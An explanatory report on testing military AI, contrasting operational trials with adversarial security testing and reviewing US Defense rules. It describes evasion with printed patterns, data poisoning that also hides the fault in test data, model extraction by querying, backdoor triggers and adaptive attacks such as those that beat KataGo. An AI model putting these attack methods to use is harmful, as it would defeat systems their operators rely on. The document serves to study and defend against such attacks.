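# Operational testing and adversarial security testing of military AI systems

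## What operational testing and adversarial security testing each examine

In operational testing of a military AI system, typical users operate the system in realistic conditions so that testers can judge whether it accomplishes its mission. Adversarial security testing, or adversarial testing for short, is a deliberate search for inputs or actions that make the system fail. Armed forces ran operational tests long before their equipment contained AI, while adversarial testing grew out of computer security. The two overlap because a realistic trial includes an enemy, but testers choose the test cases differently for each, so the two provide different information about the system. Much of the public detail comes from the United States, where the Department of Defense (DoD) publishes its test rules. The DoD now also issues documents as the Department of War.

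### Developmental, operational and live fire testing

Developmental testing, which comes first, checks a system and its parts against their technical specification, for example by testing whether a camera resolves an object of a given size or whether two pieces of software exchange messages correctly. The Defense Science Board's *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024), written by a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, equates developmental testing with verification, which means checking that a system meets its requirements. Operational testing corresponds to validation, which means checking that the system performs as intended. US law describes operational testing as a field test, under realistic conditions, of whether equipment is effective and suitable "for use in combat by typical military users".

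Developmental and operational testing have traditionally run in sequence. A system that fails developmental testing goes back to its engineers, and one that fails operational testing goes back to developmental testing. A system that passes operational testing is cleared for the field. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the Department of the Air Force (DAF), concludes that this sequence has worked well for most of the department's weapons for about 70 years but does not work for AI, because developers have to retrain a deployed model whenever conditions shift.

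In Instruction 5000.98, its general rulebook on operational testing, DoD (2024) names several types of test according to when they happen. Early assessments may use only documents and simulation, while operational assessments may use equipment that is not yet ready for production. The initial operational test comes before full production or full deployment and requires a system representative of what troops will receive. Follow-on tests come after a modification, a new mission or a new threat, and DoD asks for them on a more responsive schedule where a system contains AI. A fifth type, the operational demonstration, is for rapid prototyping programmes.

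In US programmes, live fire testing examines survivability, meaning what happens to a system and its crew when the enemy attacks, and lethality, meaning what the system's own weapons do to a target. Under the December 2024 instruction, testers direct the threats likely in combat, or accredited stand-ins for them, at a system configured for combat. Those threats include cyberattack and electromagnetic attack as well as missiles and shells. A companion manual on AI-enabled and autonomous systems, Manual 5000.101 (DoD, 2024), requires live fire testing to include attacks on the AI itself, such as attempts to fool a neural network.

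Different organisations run these tests:

- **Developmental tests** are the work of contractors and government test centres. In the Air Force much of it falls to the Air Force Test Center. The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering oversees selected programmes.
- **Operational tests** belong to the operational test agencies. Each military department has an independent one that reports directly to the head of the service. The contractor's employees may take part only in roles they would also have once the system is in use.
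- **Live fire tests** fall to organisations that the programme manager names.

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who advises the Secretary of Defense, monitors selected programmes in both operational and live fire testing and reports on them independently.

That last office has shrunk. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress, and the figures in its *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 a month later and 45 in January 2026. The office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. The reorganisation streamlined some processes, but GAO found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported that the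 office had also pulled all its public reports from its website, which leaves outsiders less to check. As of March 2026, DoD planned to revise its test policies by the end of the year, according to GAO.

### What "effective, suitable and survivable" mean

These words have fixed meanings in US testing, and the meanings are broader than ordinary usage suggests.

A system is operationally *effective* to the degree that the unit equipped with it can carry out its missions, so an excellent sensor may still be ineffective if it confuses its operators. A system is *suitable* if the force can place it in the field and keep it there, which depends on reliability, maintenance, training, safety, transport and the human interface. It is *survivable* if the system and its users can withstand an enemy attack and resume the mission.

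DoD divides survivability into parts that apply fairly well to AI. Susceptibility is whether the enemy can engage the system, vulnerability is the weakness an attack exploits, and recoverability is how quickly and fully the unit regains its capability. To attack an image-recognition system, for example, an opponent would have to get a deceptive pattern in front of the camera, and the model would have to misread it. Recovery would then depend largely on whether the operator notices and switches to searching by eye.

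DoD requires operational testing to take place in contested environments, a term that covers enemy efforts to deceive as well as to destroy. However, the threats that testers bring in must be *representative*, meaning the kind the unit would meet in real operations. A representative enemy jams radios and hides vehicles under nets because enemies generally do so. An adversarial tester studies the particular system being tested and looks for the pattern, angle or corrupted file that defeats it. No rule prevents a test agency from doing both in the same trial, but a trial with representative threats does not automatically include adversarial testing.

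### A trained model, and an invented drone detector

In a hypothetical system, a drone carries a camera and an AI detector that finds vehicles in aerial images. When the detector finds a vehicle, it marks the location on a screen for a human operator, who looks at the image and decides what to report. The mission succeeds if the operator correctly reports the vehicles in the assigned area within the time allowed.

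In conventional software, a programmer would write the rules for recognising a vehicle, such as a range of sizes and shapes, and an engineer could trace a missed truck to a rule and correct it. A trained model learns from thousands of aerial images, in which people have marked the vehicles, instead of from written rules. A training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the marks. What the model has learned about vehicles is spread across those numbers, and it may include coincidences in the images, such as most trucks being on roads.

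The AI manual notes that training involves chance, so the same data can yield different models in different runs. A test result therefore applies to one trained version of the detector and may not hold after retraining. The data also need to be kept in separate sets. Developers use a *training set* to teach the model and a *validation set* to tune it, and they share a *test set* with the testers to measure the finished product. DoD adds an independent test set that has no images in common with the others. Testers keep it from the developers to prevent them from tuning the model to it, whether on purpose or by habit.

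The usual scores for a vehicle detector are precision, the share of its detections that are real vehicles, and recall, the share of real vehicles that it detects. Neither measures mission success. An operator may dismiss a false detection in two seconds or spend a minute on it, and one missed vehicle may matter more than ten detected ones. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, warns more generally that technical measures of a model may not correlate directly with operational performance (CNAS, 2025).

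### Unfamiliar conditions and deliberate attacks

The detector can fail even without an enemy. *Out-of-distribution data* differ from the training data, but nobody chose them to cause failure. If all the training images show dry farmland in summer, the drone's images of the same fields under snow are out of distribution. The National Academies consider it certain that any deployed model will encounter such data. The independent test set is supposed to include them, so it tests the detector's robustness to variety.

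Unlike snow, attacks are chosen by an adversary. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US standards institute NIST, defines common terms for them. Four of these terms matter most for a system like the drone detector.

*Evasion* leaves a deployed model intact but changes its input so that it gives a wrong output. A crew might cover a truck with a printed pattern that looks odd to a human observer but causes the detector to miss the truck.

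*Poisoning* happens earlier, when someone corrupts the training, validation or test data so that the model or its evaluation goes wrong. If a person with access to the image collection removes the marks from every picture of one type of launcher, the detector may learn to ignore that launcher. Removing those marks from the test data too would make the fault harder to notice, because the detector would not lose points for missing the launcher.

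*Extraction* is the theft of a model, or of information about it, usually by putting many queries to it and recording the answers. An opponent who obtains a copy of the detector's software in a sealed unit could feed it images, collect the outputs and train a close imitation. The loss is one of secrecy at first, but the imitation also gives the opponent something to practise on. (The AI manual lists extraction among the attacks that live fire testing must include, yet its glossary defines the word only as retrieving information from data with AI techniques. The security meaning is the one that makes sense in that list.)

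An *adaptive attack* can use any of these methods, but the attacker designs it with knowledge of the particular defence. Suppose the drone programme adds a filter that rejects images containing bright, high-contrast patches. The filter will look excellent against a non-adaptive attacker who keeps using the old bright pattern, but an adaptive attacker who knows about the filter will print a dull pattern to avoid triggering it.

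The most precise definitions of an adaptive attack come from work on language models, but they are based on what the attacker knows, so they apply equally to attacks on a drone. The attacker doesn't need complete knowledge. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) gives its adaptive attacker the defence's mechanism and decision rules but not the model's internal numbers, and allows up to ten rounds of trial and feedback. The attack can also be simple. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), a study of defences for language models that look up documents, describes its own adaptive attack as minimal and compares the successful attacker to someone who had read the specification. It also restates a strict rule from earlier work by Carlini and colleagues that testing a defence only against attacks that predate it provides no evidence that it works.

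To apply such a rule, a tester needs a *threat model*, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. Without one, "the detector resisted attack" is ambiguous, because the attacker could be a technician with a stencil or a state laboratory with a stolen copy of the detector.

### The two kinds of test side by side

Suppose the drone programme requires a mission success rate of 0.80. In operational trials over varied terrain and weather, the unit succeeds in 0.90 of its missions. When a red team, a group authorised to act as the attacker, uses patterns designed against this detector, success falls to 0.70. All three figures are invented for illustration. The fall of 0.20 is the *mission effect* of the attack, which is distinct from any change in the detector's precision or recall, and it takes the unit from above the requirement to below it.

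Smith (2023) draws a similar contrast in *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Artificial Intelligence Components*, a set of slides prepared at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. In his account, testing compares a system with its requirements, while security assessment looks for vulnerabilities even if the system meets every requirement. This description of testing fits developmental testing best, since an operational test examines the mission as well as the specification. But a system that passes an operational test may still have vulnerabilities too. Smith also recommends having independent specialists in machine learning and in attacks on it work alongside people who know the application.

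| | Operational testing | Adversarial security testing |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | Can a typical unit accomplish the mission with this system in realistic conditions? | Can an opponent with stated knowledge, access and resources make the system fail, and what does that do to the mission? |
| How testers choose the cases | To represent expected missions, terrain, weather and enemy behaviour | By searching for failures and using each result to guide the next attempt |
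| Who runs it | An independent operational test agency, with ordinary military users | A red team with skills in machine learning and cyber security; in the US the work may sit in developmental, operational or live fire testing |
| What they measure | Mission success, reliability, workload, safety and survival against representative threats | Which attacks work, how much effort and access they need, and their mission effect |
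| What counts as a pass | Performance meets the requirement across the planned conditions (drone example: 0.90 against 0.80) | Strong attackers within the threat model cannot reliably push performance below the requirement (drone example: 0.70, a fail) |

The bottom-right entry is the hardest to satisfy. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes the custom in computer security of counting a defence as robust only if the strongest human attackers, with large computing budgets, cannot reliably get past it. No test team can hire every strong attacker, so a pass always depends on how good the team was and how long it had. Operational tests also have limits, but their planners can list the conditions they meant to cover and count how many they reached.

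Although the table separates the two kinds of testing, attacks need not wait for a late specialist event. DoD's guidebook on developmental testing of autonomous systems includes adversarial testing among its methods (DoD, 2025), and Jamison (2026) reported a separate manual for cyber testing during development.

The drone detector can score 0.90 in a fair operational trial that includes snow and unfamiliar terrain, and still drop to 0.70 against an opponent who has studied it. A programme that has run only the operational trial, without an adversarial security test, has not measured the lower score.

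## Why performance and out-of-distribution tests do not show resistance to attack

Operational trials estimate how often a system fails on the inputs it happens to meet, but an opponent chooses inputs deliberately. More trials of the hypothetical drone detector would therefore have narrowed the uncertainty around its higher score without revealing its lower score against an opponent who had studied it.

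### Average, shifted and worst-case error

Write f for the detector, x for an image and y for the correct answer. Let L be 1 when the detector's output is wrong and 0 when it is right, and let E stand for the expected value. The operational distribution P describes which images missions will produce and how often. A shifted distribution Q might describe the same missions under snow. Three quantities then need separate names:

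- Average error: A = E[L(f(x), y)], for images drawn from P.
- Shifted error: S = E[L(f(x), y)], for images drawn from Q.
- Worst-case error: W(ε) = E[max L(f(x + δ), y)], for images drawn from P, where the maximum runs over every change δ of size at most ε.

A is the share of ordinary images that the detector gets wrong, and S is the share it gets wrong in the new conditions. W is the share of ordinary images that an opponent could turn into errors with changes within the budget ε, assuming that a truck is still a truck after the change. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives a similar worst-case formula and separately defines out-of-distribution robustness, where the object stays the same but its background or style changes.

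A change of zero is always within the budget, so W can never be smaller than A. A low worst-case error therefore guarantees a low average error, but not the reverse. For example, a detector could be right about every image except those in which 16 particular pixels have one particular combination of brightness values. With 256 possible values per pixel, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ combinations, and images of farmland or snow are very unlikely to contain that one during the life of the programme. A and S are therefore both practically zero, but W is 1 if an opponent can set those 16 pixels.

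Someone who poisons the training data may try to build such a detector. The result is a *backdoor*, a fault that has no effect until its trigger appears. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of their Air Force study, describes testing against all possible triggers as intractable. According to the chapter, ordinary performance tests find an attack only if it pushes general performance below the required range.

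Measuring a detector's worst-case error under attack does not replace measuring its error on out-of-distribution data either. Snow changes nearly every pixel by far more than the small limits researchers usually set for attacks, so a detector can resist every change within those limits and still fail in snow.

### What 59 missions without a failure establish

Suppose the unit flies 59 missions without a failure. If the true failure rate were 5%, the chance of this would be 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.048. Because that is below 0.05, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. Fifty-eight missions would not be enough, since 0.95⁵⁸ is about 0.051. Showing with the same confidence that the failure rate is below 1% requires 299 missions without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.1% requires 2,995.

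The calculation multiplies 0.95 by itself, which is valid only if each mission is an independent draw from the distribution that the claim is about. Fifty-nine flights over one valley on one clear afternoon would not meet that condition, and an opponent violates it more severely. Suppose the detector always misses a truck in a certain position and light, a combination that occurs by chance once in 10,000 missions. There is about a 0.6% chance that the 59 flights would include it, but an opponent who discovers it can try to arrange it every time.

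Red-team results have the same limit: 59 failed attacks bound only the success rate of attacks drawn the way those were drawn.

### Random noise and chosen changes

Testers often add random noise to images to imitate a poor sensor. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, related a model's error rate on such noisy images to the distance between the original image and the nearest image the model gets wrong. This relation shows how much an opponent gains by choosing how to alter the image instead of altering it at random.

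An image can be treated as a point with one coordinate for every colour value of every pixel. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates. Gaussian noise of size s adds an independent random amount, with standard deviation s, to each coordinate. In a simplified model, the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, like a plane cutting through this space, and the clean image lies on the correct side of the boundary at distance d from it.

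Only the component of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can move the image across it. This component is normally distributed with standard deviation s, so the error rate in noise is Φ(−d/s), where d is the image's distance from the boundary and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution function. Solving for d gives d = −s Φ⁻¹(error rate), so an error rate of 1% corresponds to d = 2.33s.

The noise as a whole is far longer than that, typically s multiplied by the square root of 150,528, or about 388s, but nearly all of it is in directions that do not affect the answer. An opponent who knows which way the boundary lies can therefore cause an error with a change about 167 times smaller than the random noise that the detector answers correctly despite 99 times out of 100.

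The opponent's advantage comes from the number of coordinates. In Ford and colleagues' illustration with s = 0.1, the nearest error is about 0.23 away whatever the size of the image. With three coordinates, typical noise has length 0.17, which is less than that distance, so the opponent has no advantage. For a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, typical noise has length 5.54, about 24 times the distance to the nearest error.

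In this model, lowering the error rate under noise adds little protection against attack. Cutting it from 1% to one in a million roughly doubles the distance to the boundary, from 2.33s to 4.75s, but the change an opponent needs is still about 80 times smaller than the noise. To confirm a rate of one in a million at 95% confidence, a tester would need about three million trials without a failure.

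Neural networks do not have straight boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on several image classifiers. They measured the noise level at which each image reached a 1% error rate, then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent, a standard attack that alters the image in small steps that increase the model's loss. For most images, the distance to the error they found was close to the prediction. In one example, the model classified 0.1% of the noisy copies of an image as "miniature poodle". The formula predicted that the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189, while the noise had a length of about 31.

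The approximation fails for some models that have had *adversarial training*, in which developers attack the model during training and teach it the right answers to the attacked images. For one such model, the smallest change that caused an error was larger than the approximation predicted. Another, which classified handwritten digits, resisted small changes well but did no better on noisy images than before. A tester who estimated that model's resistance from its performance in noise would have underrated it.

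But a curved boundary does not generally help the defender. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which holds for error regions of any shape, implies that if at least 1% of the noisy copies of an image are errors, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within 2.33s of an error. A straight boundary is the most favourable case for the defender. The theorem does not limit how far the clean original is from an error. All these distances also assume an opponent who can adjust every pixel, which someone painting a truck cannot do.

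### Whether robustness to natural change carries over

The gap could still be small if the models that cope best with weather and terrain also resist attack best. Early evidence on a related question gave reason to doubt this. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), by Taori and colleagues, examined whether models that handle artificial image changes also handle natural ones. Robustness to artificial changes was a weak predictor at best. Techniques meant to make models robust often failed on natural shifts, and only training on more diverse data helped with several of those shifts. These results are a reason not to substitute one robustness score for another, but they do not show whether a model that handles natural shifts withstands attack.

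A model's score on shifted data can also partly reflect its ordinary accuracy. *CNS-Bench* (2025) exposed image classifiers to shifts of increasing strength and found that larger models lost less accuracy. In one model family, however, this advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for ordinary accuracy, and the remaining correlation with size was −0.36. A programme that presents good scores on ordinary and shifted data as separate evidence may therefore be counting much of the same evidence twice.

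Good performance under one distribution shift also does not show that a system will perform well under another. *AegisBench* (2026) tests detectors that look for people in aerial images during search and rescue, a task similar to the hypothetical drone's. Three detectors lost at most 11% of their recall in simulated rain but all of it in simulated low light.

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), from the University of Mannheim and the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, is the most direct comparison of natural and adversarial robustness. It tested 61 object detectors and 76 segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel. For each model, it recorded the worst result under corruptions such as fog, snow and blur, and the worst under attacks on the pixel values.

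For segmentation, the outcome depended on how the researchers measured the attacker's budget. When the budget allowed every colour value to change by up to 8 levels out of 255, almost all the models failed completely, so the researchers could not rank them by resistance and compare that ranking with the corruption scores. When the budget limited the total size of the change, resistance to attack and robustness to corruption rose together, but only loosely. The researchers concluded that work on one may not improve the other. Among the object detectors, even ordinary performance had only a weak positive correlation with resistance. The attacks were not tailored to individual detectors, so the results probably overstate the detectors' resistance.

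Attacks and bad conditions can also make each other worse. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) reports tests of ten image classifiers against adversarial patches, which are patterns that cover a small part of the picture. The accuracy of ResNet-18, a widely used classifier, fell from 76% to 30% with the patches alone. The patches succeeded substantially more often on images that also contained noise. A team that tests bad conditions and attacks separately would miss this effect.

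Other studies work in the opposite direction, hardening a model against attack and then testing it under natural change. In one of these, *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), Mouton, Rabe and colleagues also offer an explanation of why fragile models can score well on ordinary tests. They altered small medical images slightly so that a trained model assigned each one to a randomly chosen wrong class. They then relabelled each image with that wrong class and trained a new model on only these images. To a specialist, the new training set would look like ordinary pictures with the wrong labels. Yet the new model scored 59% on the original, correctly labelled test images of one tissue dataset, where guessing would give 11%.

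The model could only have learned from faint patterns that people do not recognise and that a tiny change can reverse. Those patterns predict the right answer on ordinary data, so using them raises a model's score on a performance test, but an attack removes them. Under a strong standard attack, the ordinarily trained models fell to about 0% accuracy on all five datasets, while adversarially trained ones kept between 57% and 74%.

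Mouton and colleagues found that adversarial training also helped with natural-looking corruptions on four of the five datasets. On the tissue images, it raised accuracy under corruption from 25% to 46% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 89% to 76%. The corruptions were artificial, the images were only 32 pixels wide, and the researchers did not test detection.

*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) reports contrary evidence from CLIP, a widely used model that links images and text. A version that developers had hardened by adversarial training did worse than the original on difficult natural images in most cases. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026), a theoretical paper, is compatible with both results. It accepts the usual trade-off between robustness to attack and robustness to distribution shift, but identifies particular conditions in which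 adversarial perturbations improve performance under shift. The benefit from hardening therefore seems to depend on the model and the data, and a programme would have to measure it for its own detector.

### How superhuman Go programs lost to weak players

Immaturity can't explain why computer Go programs are vulnerable to attack, though it might explain the weakness of image classifiers, which make many mistakes even without an opponent. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture enemy stones by surrounding them. The best programs play far better than any human, and they learned entirely by playing against a strong opponent.

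In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo trained by playing against itself, and it searches through possible continuations before each move. Its strength depends largely on the number of search steps, called visits. The researchers estimate that at 4,096 visits per move, it is already much stronger than the best human players.

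The attackers were Go programs too, but they trained against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only how to beat it. They could submit any position to KataGo's network and record the output, but they could not see the network's internal numbers. They trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as their win rate rose.

One attacker, trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It steered games into positions where KataGo passed too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules in use. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

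The researchers then ran the same training procedure against the repaired program, and it produced an attacker with a different method. A test programme might have declared the fault repaired before taking this step. The new attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often reversed that estimate only one move before the capture.

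The ring attacker won all 1,048 of its games against the repaired program when the program played without search, and 95.7% of 1,052 games when it used 4,096 visits a move. More search lowered the attacker's win rate but did not stop the attack. Against KataGo without the passing rule, the attacker won 82% of 50 games at a million visits a move and 72% of 50 games at ten million, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Training this attacker took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

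Both attackers play Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs, so a tester who ranked opponents by general strength would have left them out of the trial. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo widely since 2019, and as far as the researchers knew, no one had exploited the weakness. A person can also carry out the attack without a computer's help. A Go expert on the team learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, in one case after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Without retraining, the attacking program did much worse against other Go programs, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

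In December 2022 KataGo's developer began starting a small share of the training games, at first 0.08%, from positions typical of the ring attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training the defender for nine rounds. In the other, they built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a different network design, in case the original design caused the vulnerability. The table combines their results with those of Wang and colleagues.

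| Defence | Games won by an attack that predates the defence | Games won by an attack trained against the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Rule against early passing | 0 of 1,000, no search | 100% with no search; 95.7% at 4,096 visits |
| Ring positions in training, version of May 2023 | 0 of 50 at 32 visits | 47% at 4,096 visits; 17.5% at 100,000 |
| The same, December 2023 | not listed | 65% at 4,096 visits |
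| The same, May 2024 | not listed | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | a low single-digit percentage | 42% at 65,536 visits; a separately trained attacker won 81% at 512 but 4% at 4,096 |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

The middle column gives the results of retesting with the known attack, and by that measure every defence looks excellent. The right-hand column shows why each repair must also be tested with an adaptive attack. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring, and the researchers describe the differences as subtle to a human player. One was a new kind of attack that led the December 2023 version to give away two stones for no benefit, and it won 91% of games at 512 visits.

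The defences did make attacks take more computing. In the nine-round scheme, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work.

The Go attackers could also practise without limit against an exact copy of the target, which an enemy may be unable to do. The National Academies consider attacks that need unimpeded access to a model unlikely to be practical against deployed Air Force systems with conventional cyber defences. They warn in the same chapter, however, that an attack developed on a more accessible model may carry over to the real one. The low win rates against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo suggest that such transfer often works poorly when a program carries out the attack, whereas the human expert needed only to understand the idea.

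### One problem of generalisation, or two

Some researchers regard failures in unfamiliar conditions and failures under attack as the same defect. Ford and colleagues argue that the errors caused by random noise and those found by an attacker lie in the same region of wrong answers, with the attacker's errors closer to the original image. In their experiments, adversarial training and training on noisy images each improved the average score over a set of standard corruptions, and training on noise gave some resistance to attack. They also found that several published defences, later broken by other researchers, had not improved accuracy on noisy images, so a simple noise test would have raised suspicion early.

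Their own results include exceptions. Adversarial training made one model much worse under some corruptions. With the most severe loss of contrast, it scored 55%, against 86% for the ordinary model, and it also had trouble with fog. Another model scored 57% on strongly noisy images but 10% on the same images after file compression that a person would hardly notice. A drone that sends compressed video to its operator could have a similar drop in performance without any enemy action, so the test images should go through the same compression as the real ones.

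More varied training data can remove weaknesses that an opponent could exploit. If the drone detector has learned to associate trucks with roads, a crew can hide a truck by parking it in a field. Training the detector on images of trucks in fields fixes the ordinary error and prevents that trick. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues measured the general trend in 36 image models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images (*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, 2025). They applied random changes, masks, corruptions and changes of style, and counted how often these turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

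A tenfold increase in training data was associated with a drop of about 3 percentage points in that rate, and a tenfold increase in model size with a drop of about 13. On the researchers' fitted line, the rate falls by about 13 points from the smallest training set to the largest, but model size may account for part of that, since models trained on more data also tended to be larger. Careful selection of the data seemed to matter more than quantity. The researchers call all the changes they tested attacks, but none was chosen by searching for a particular model's weak points. The tests are closer to a demanding out-of-distribution test, and the results do not show how the same models would perform against an opponent who adapts.

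*When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) helps explain why both views find support. Its experiment used an artificial visual task with a known true class boundary. Ordinary test errors clustered near that boundary, where people would also hesitate, while adversarial errors turned up almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. When the attacker was limited to images that the task itself could have produced, adversarial errors fell by 90%, and those that remained looked like ordinary hard cases. So the two kinds of failure may be nearly the same on inputs that normal operation could generate, but differ on other inputs. A printed pattern on a truck's roof, for example, is physically possible but would hardly ever appear in normal operation.

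If out-of-distribution errors and vulnerability to attack are one underlying problem, candidate detectors should rank in much the same order on both tests, and money spent on varied data should improve both results. If they are two problems, the rankings will differ, and a detector chosen for its performance in snow may be among the easiest to fool. On either view, a tester cannot infer resistance to attack from a good score in bad weather, because even on Ford and colleagues' account, a detector with a very small error rate in noise still makes errors on images close to the original.

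On either view, a detector that often fails in mild noise or haze is already insecure, and the programme can send it back to the developers before paying for a red team. If several detectors pass, the programme can check which view fits its case by attacking a few of them early and comparing their ranking under attack with their ranking on the out-of-distribution test. If the rankings differ, as the segmentation results suggest they often will, the programme cannot use the cheaper out-of-distribution test to choose which candidates should get the full attack.

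## What the rules require of each kind of test

A detector's good score in bad weather does not show how it would perform against an opponent, so a test programme has to include separate attacks. US rules require attacks on military AI, but the firm requirement is in the rules for live fire testing. The provisions on test data and model scores focus on how well the model performs in varied conditions.

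The division appears in three documents that the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation issued on 9 December 2024. Instruction 5000.98, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), sets the general rules. Manual 5000.101 covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Manual 5000.99, the Department of Defense's *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024), explains how to test a system against every kind of enemy action, from missiles to cyberattack (below, "the survivability manual"). The instruction refers testers of AI systems to a Manual 5000.97, although the AI manual issued the same day is numbered 5000.101.

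Much depends on single verbs in these documents. "Must" and "will" create a duty, while "may" and "consider" leave the decision to the programme.

### Varied data and ordinary scores

The AI manual requires each programme to have a plan for its data, including the independent test set that testers keep from the developers. Testers draw this set from existing scenarios, such as defence planning scenarios, and it must represent real operations. It must allow for spurious or erroneous inputs, such as a damaged video frame. It must also contain out-of-distribution samples to demonstrate robustness to "diverse and changing operational and environmental conditions".

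For the hypothetical drone detector, those samples might show snow, an unfamiliar region or the output of a new camera. An existing scenario is unlikely to include a pattern that someone printed after studying this detector's mistakes. Testers could add images of such patterns later, since the manual encourages them to enlarge the independent set over time. The enlarged set would help them check a repaired detector against known attacks, but would provide little evidence of how it would handle a new one.

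The operational test agency must also define how much testing is enough. The manual's examples of suitable measures are the diversity of the test data (how far they differ from the training data) and whether the data include combinations of features that occur in the operational environment. Suppose the drone programme lists four kinds of terrain, three kinds of weather and two cameras, which makes 24 combinations, and its test set covers 22 of them. Coverage is then about 92%, even if a printed pattern can hide a truck in every one of those combinations. An adversarial test needs additional criteria, such as the time and access that the attackers had, because neither measure shows how hard anyone searched for a failure.

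For the overall test strategy, the manual also names only measures of ordinary performance, such as accuracy, precision and recall, and none of performance under attack. But the strategy must explain how the programme will derive further measures for its own mission, so a programme can add the success rate of attacks or their effect on the mission. The strategy must also list the measures, including those of survivability, that testers will have to repeat as the system and the threat change.

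Some of the recommended methods are less adversarial than they sound. *Fuzz testing* feeds a system random and unexpected inputs to expose weaknesses. It works well for finding software that crashes when a file is malformed, but against a trained model it has the same weakness as testing with random noise. *Combinatorial testing* tests all possible interactions of the input parameters, but someone first has to list those parameters, and an opponent may use one that is not on the list.

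### Where attacks on the model become mandatory

The AI manual mentions adversarial attacks in several places, with stronger wording in some than in others. A passage on test methods lists robustness against adversarial inputs, alongside accuracy, precision and recall, as an example of what testers evaluate. A later passage covers testing the model, partly as a component on its own. Under that passage, testing "may include" tracking the model's performance in operationally relevant conditions, including under adversarial attack. Because the wording is "may", a programme that skipped this step would not break the rule.

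The manual's paragraph on live fire testing requires testing to include counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion and extraction. Interrogation means querying an AI system to obtain information from it. The manual's glossary does not define "counter-AI techniques", the broadest item on the list, so the programme and its red team have to agree on what the term covers before they can claim to have tested it. Testers must also consider the larger attack surface that AI creates, including the data, the model and the sensors.

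This list improved on the position a year earlier, in 2023, when the National Academies stated that the Air Force must rely on cyber defences against many attacks on AI. Cyber defences can keep an intruder away from the training images or the model file, but they can't stop a crew from covering its truck with a printed pattern to fool the model. A test that includes evasion can address that case.

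The list does not specify how strong the attacks must be, how many attempts the testers should make, what they may know about the detector, whether they may adapt to its defences, or what counts as a failure. A team that tried one pattern from an old publication on the detector for an afternoon could argue that it had included evasion. The repaired versions of KataGo would have passed a comparable test. The programme has to set these requirements itself, in its threat model and pass criteria.

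Operational and live fire test plans must both account for conditions that could push a system outside its expected limits, such as "inadvertent or malicious data poisoning" and hallucinations. The remedy is to identify and prioritise test cases within the system's performance envelope, the range of conditions in which the programme expects it to work. This suits a sensor whose data slowly degrade, but it suits a backdoor less well because the test cases are unlikely to contain the trigger.

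The rules on contracts are more helpful to an adversarial tester. Test organisations are to work with the programme manager on contract terms that give them access to the training and validation data, the model's architecture and trained parameters, and the training settings. The stated purpose is to check the developer's performance results. A red team with the same material can also mount much stronger attacks than one that sees only the detector's outputs, so a single contract clause can cover both kinds of test if it states both purposes.

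### What the survivability manual adds

The AI manual refers live fire testers to the survivability manual for procedures. That manual distinguishes two kinds of test by how the testers work with the programme. In a *cooperative* test, they try to defeat the system's protections under conditions agreed with its owner, to find weaknesses that matter to the mission. In an *adversarial* test, they act as the enemy while a unit equipped with the system carries out its mission.

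A table in the manual lists 17 activities and shows which ones the programme repeats for each acquisition decision, such as the decision to start full production. The programme always repeats cooperative tests, regression tests, which check that a change has not broken something that used to work, and the risk assessment that determines what to test. The entry for adversarial tests is "Pathway Dependent". Pathways are DoD's routes for buying systems, such as those for major equipment, software, urgent needs and rapid prototypes.

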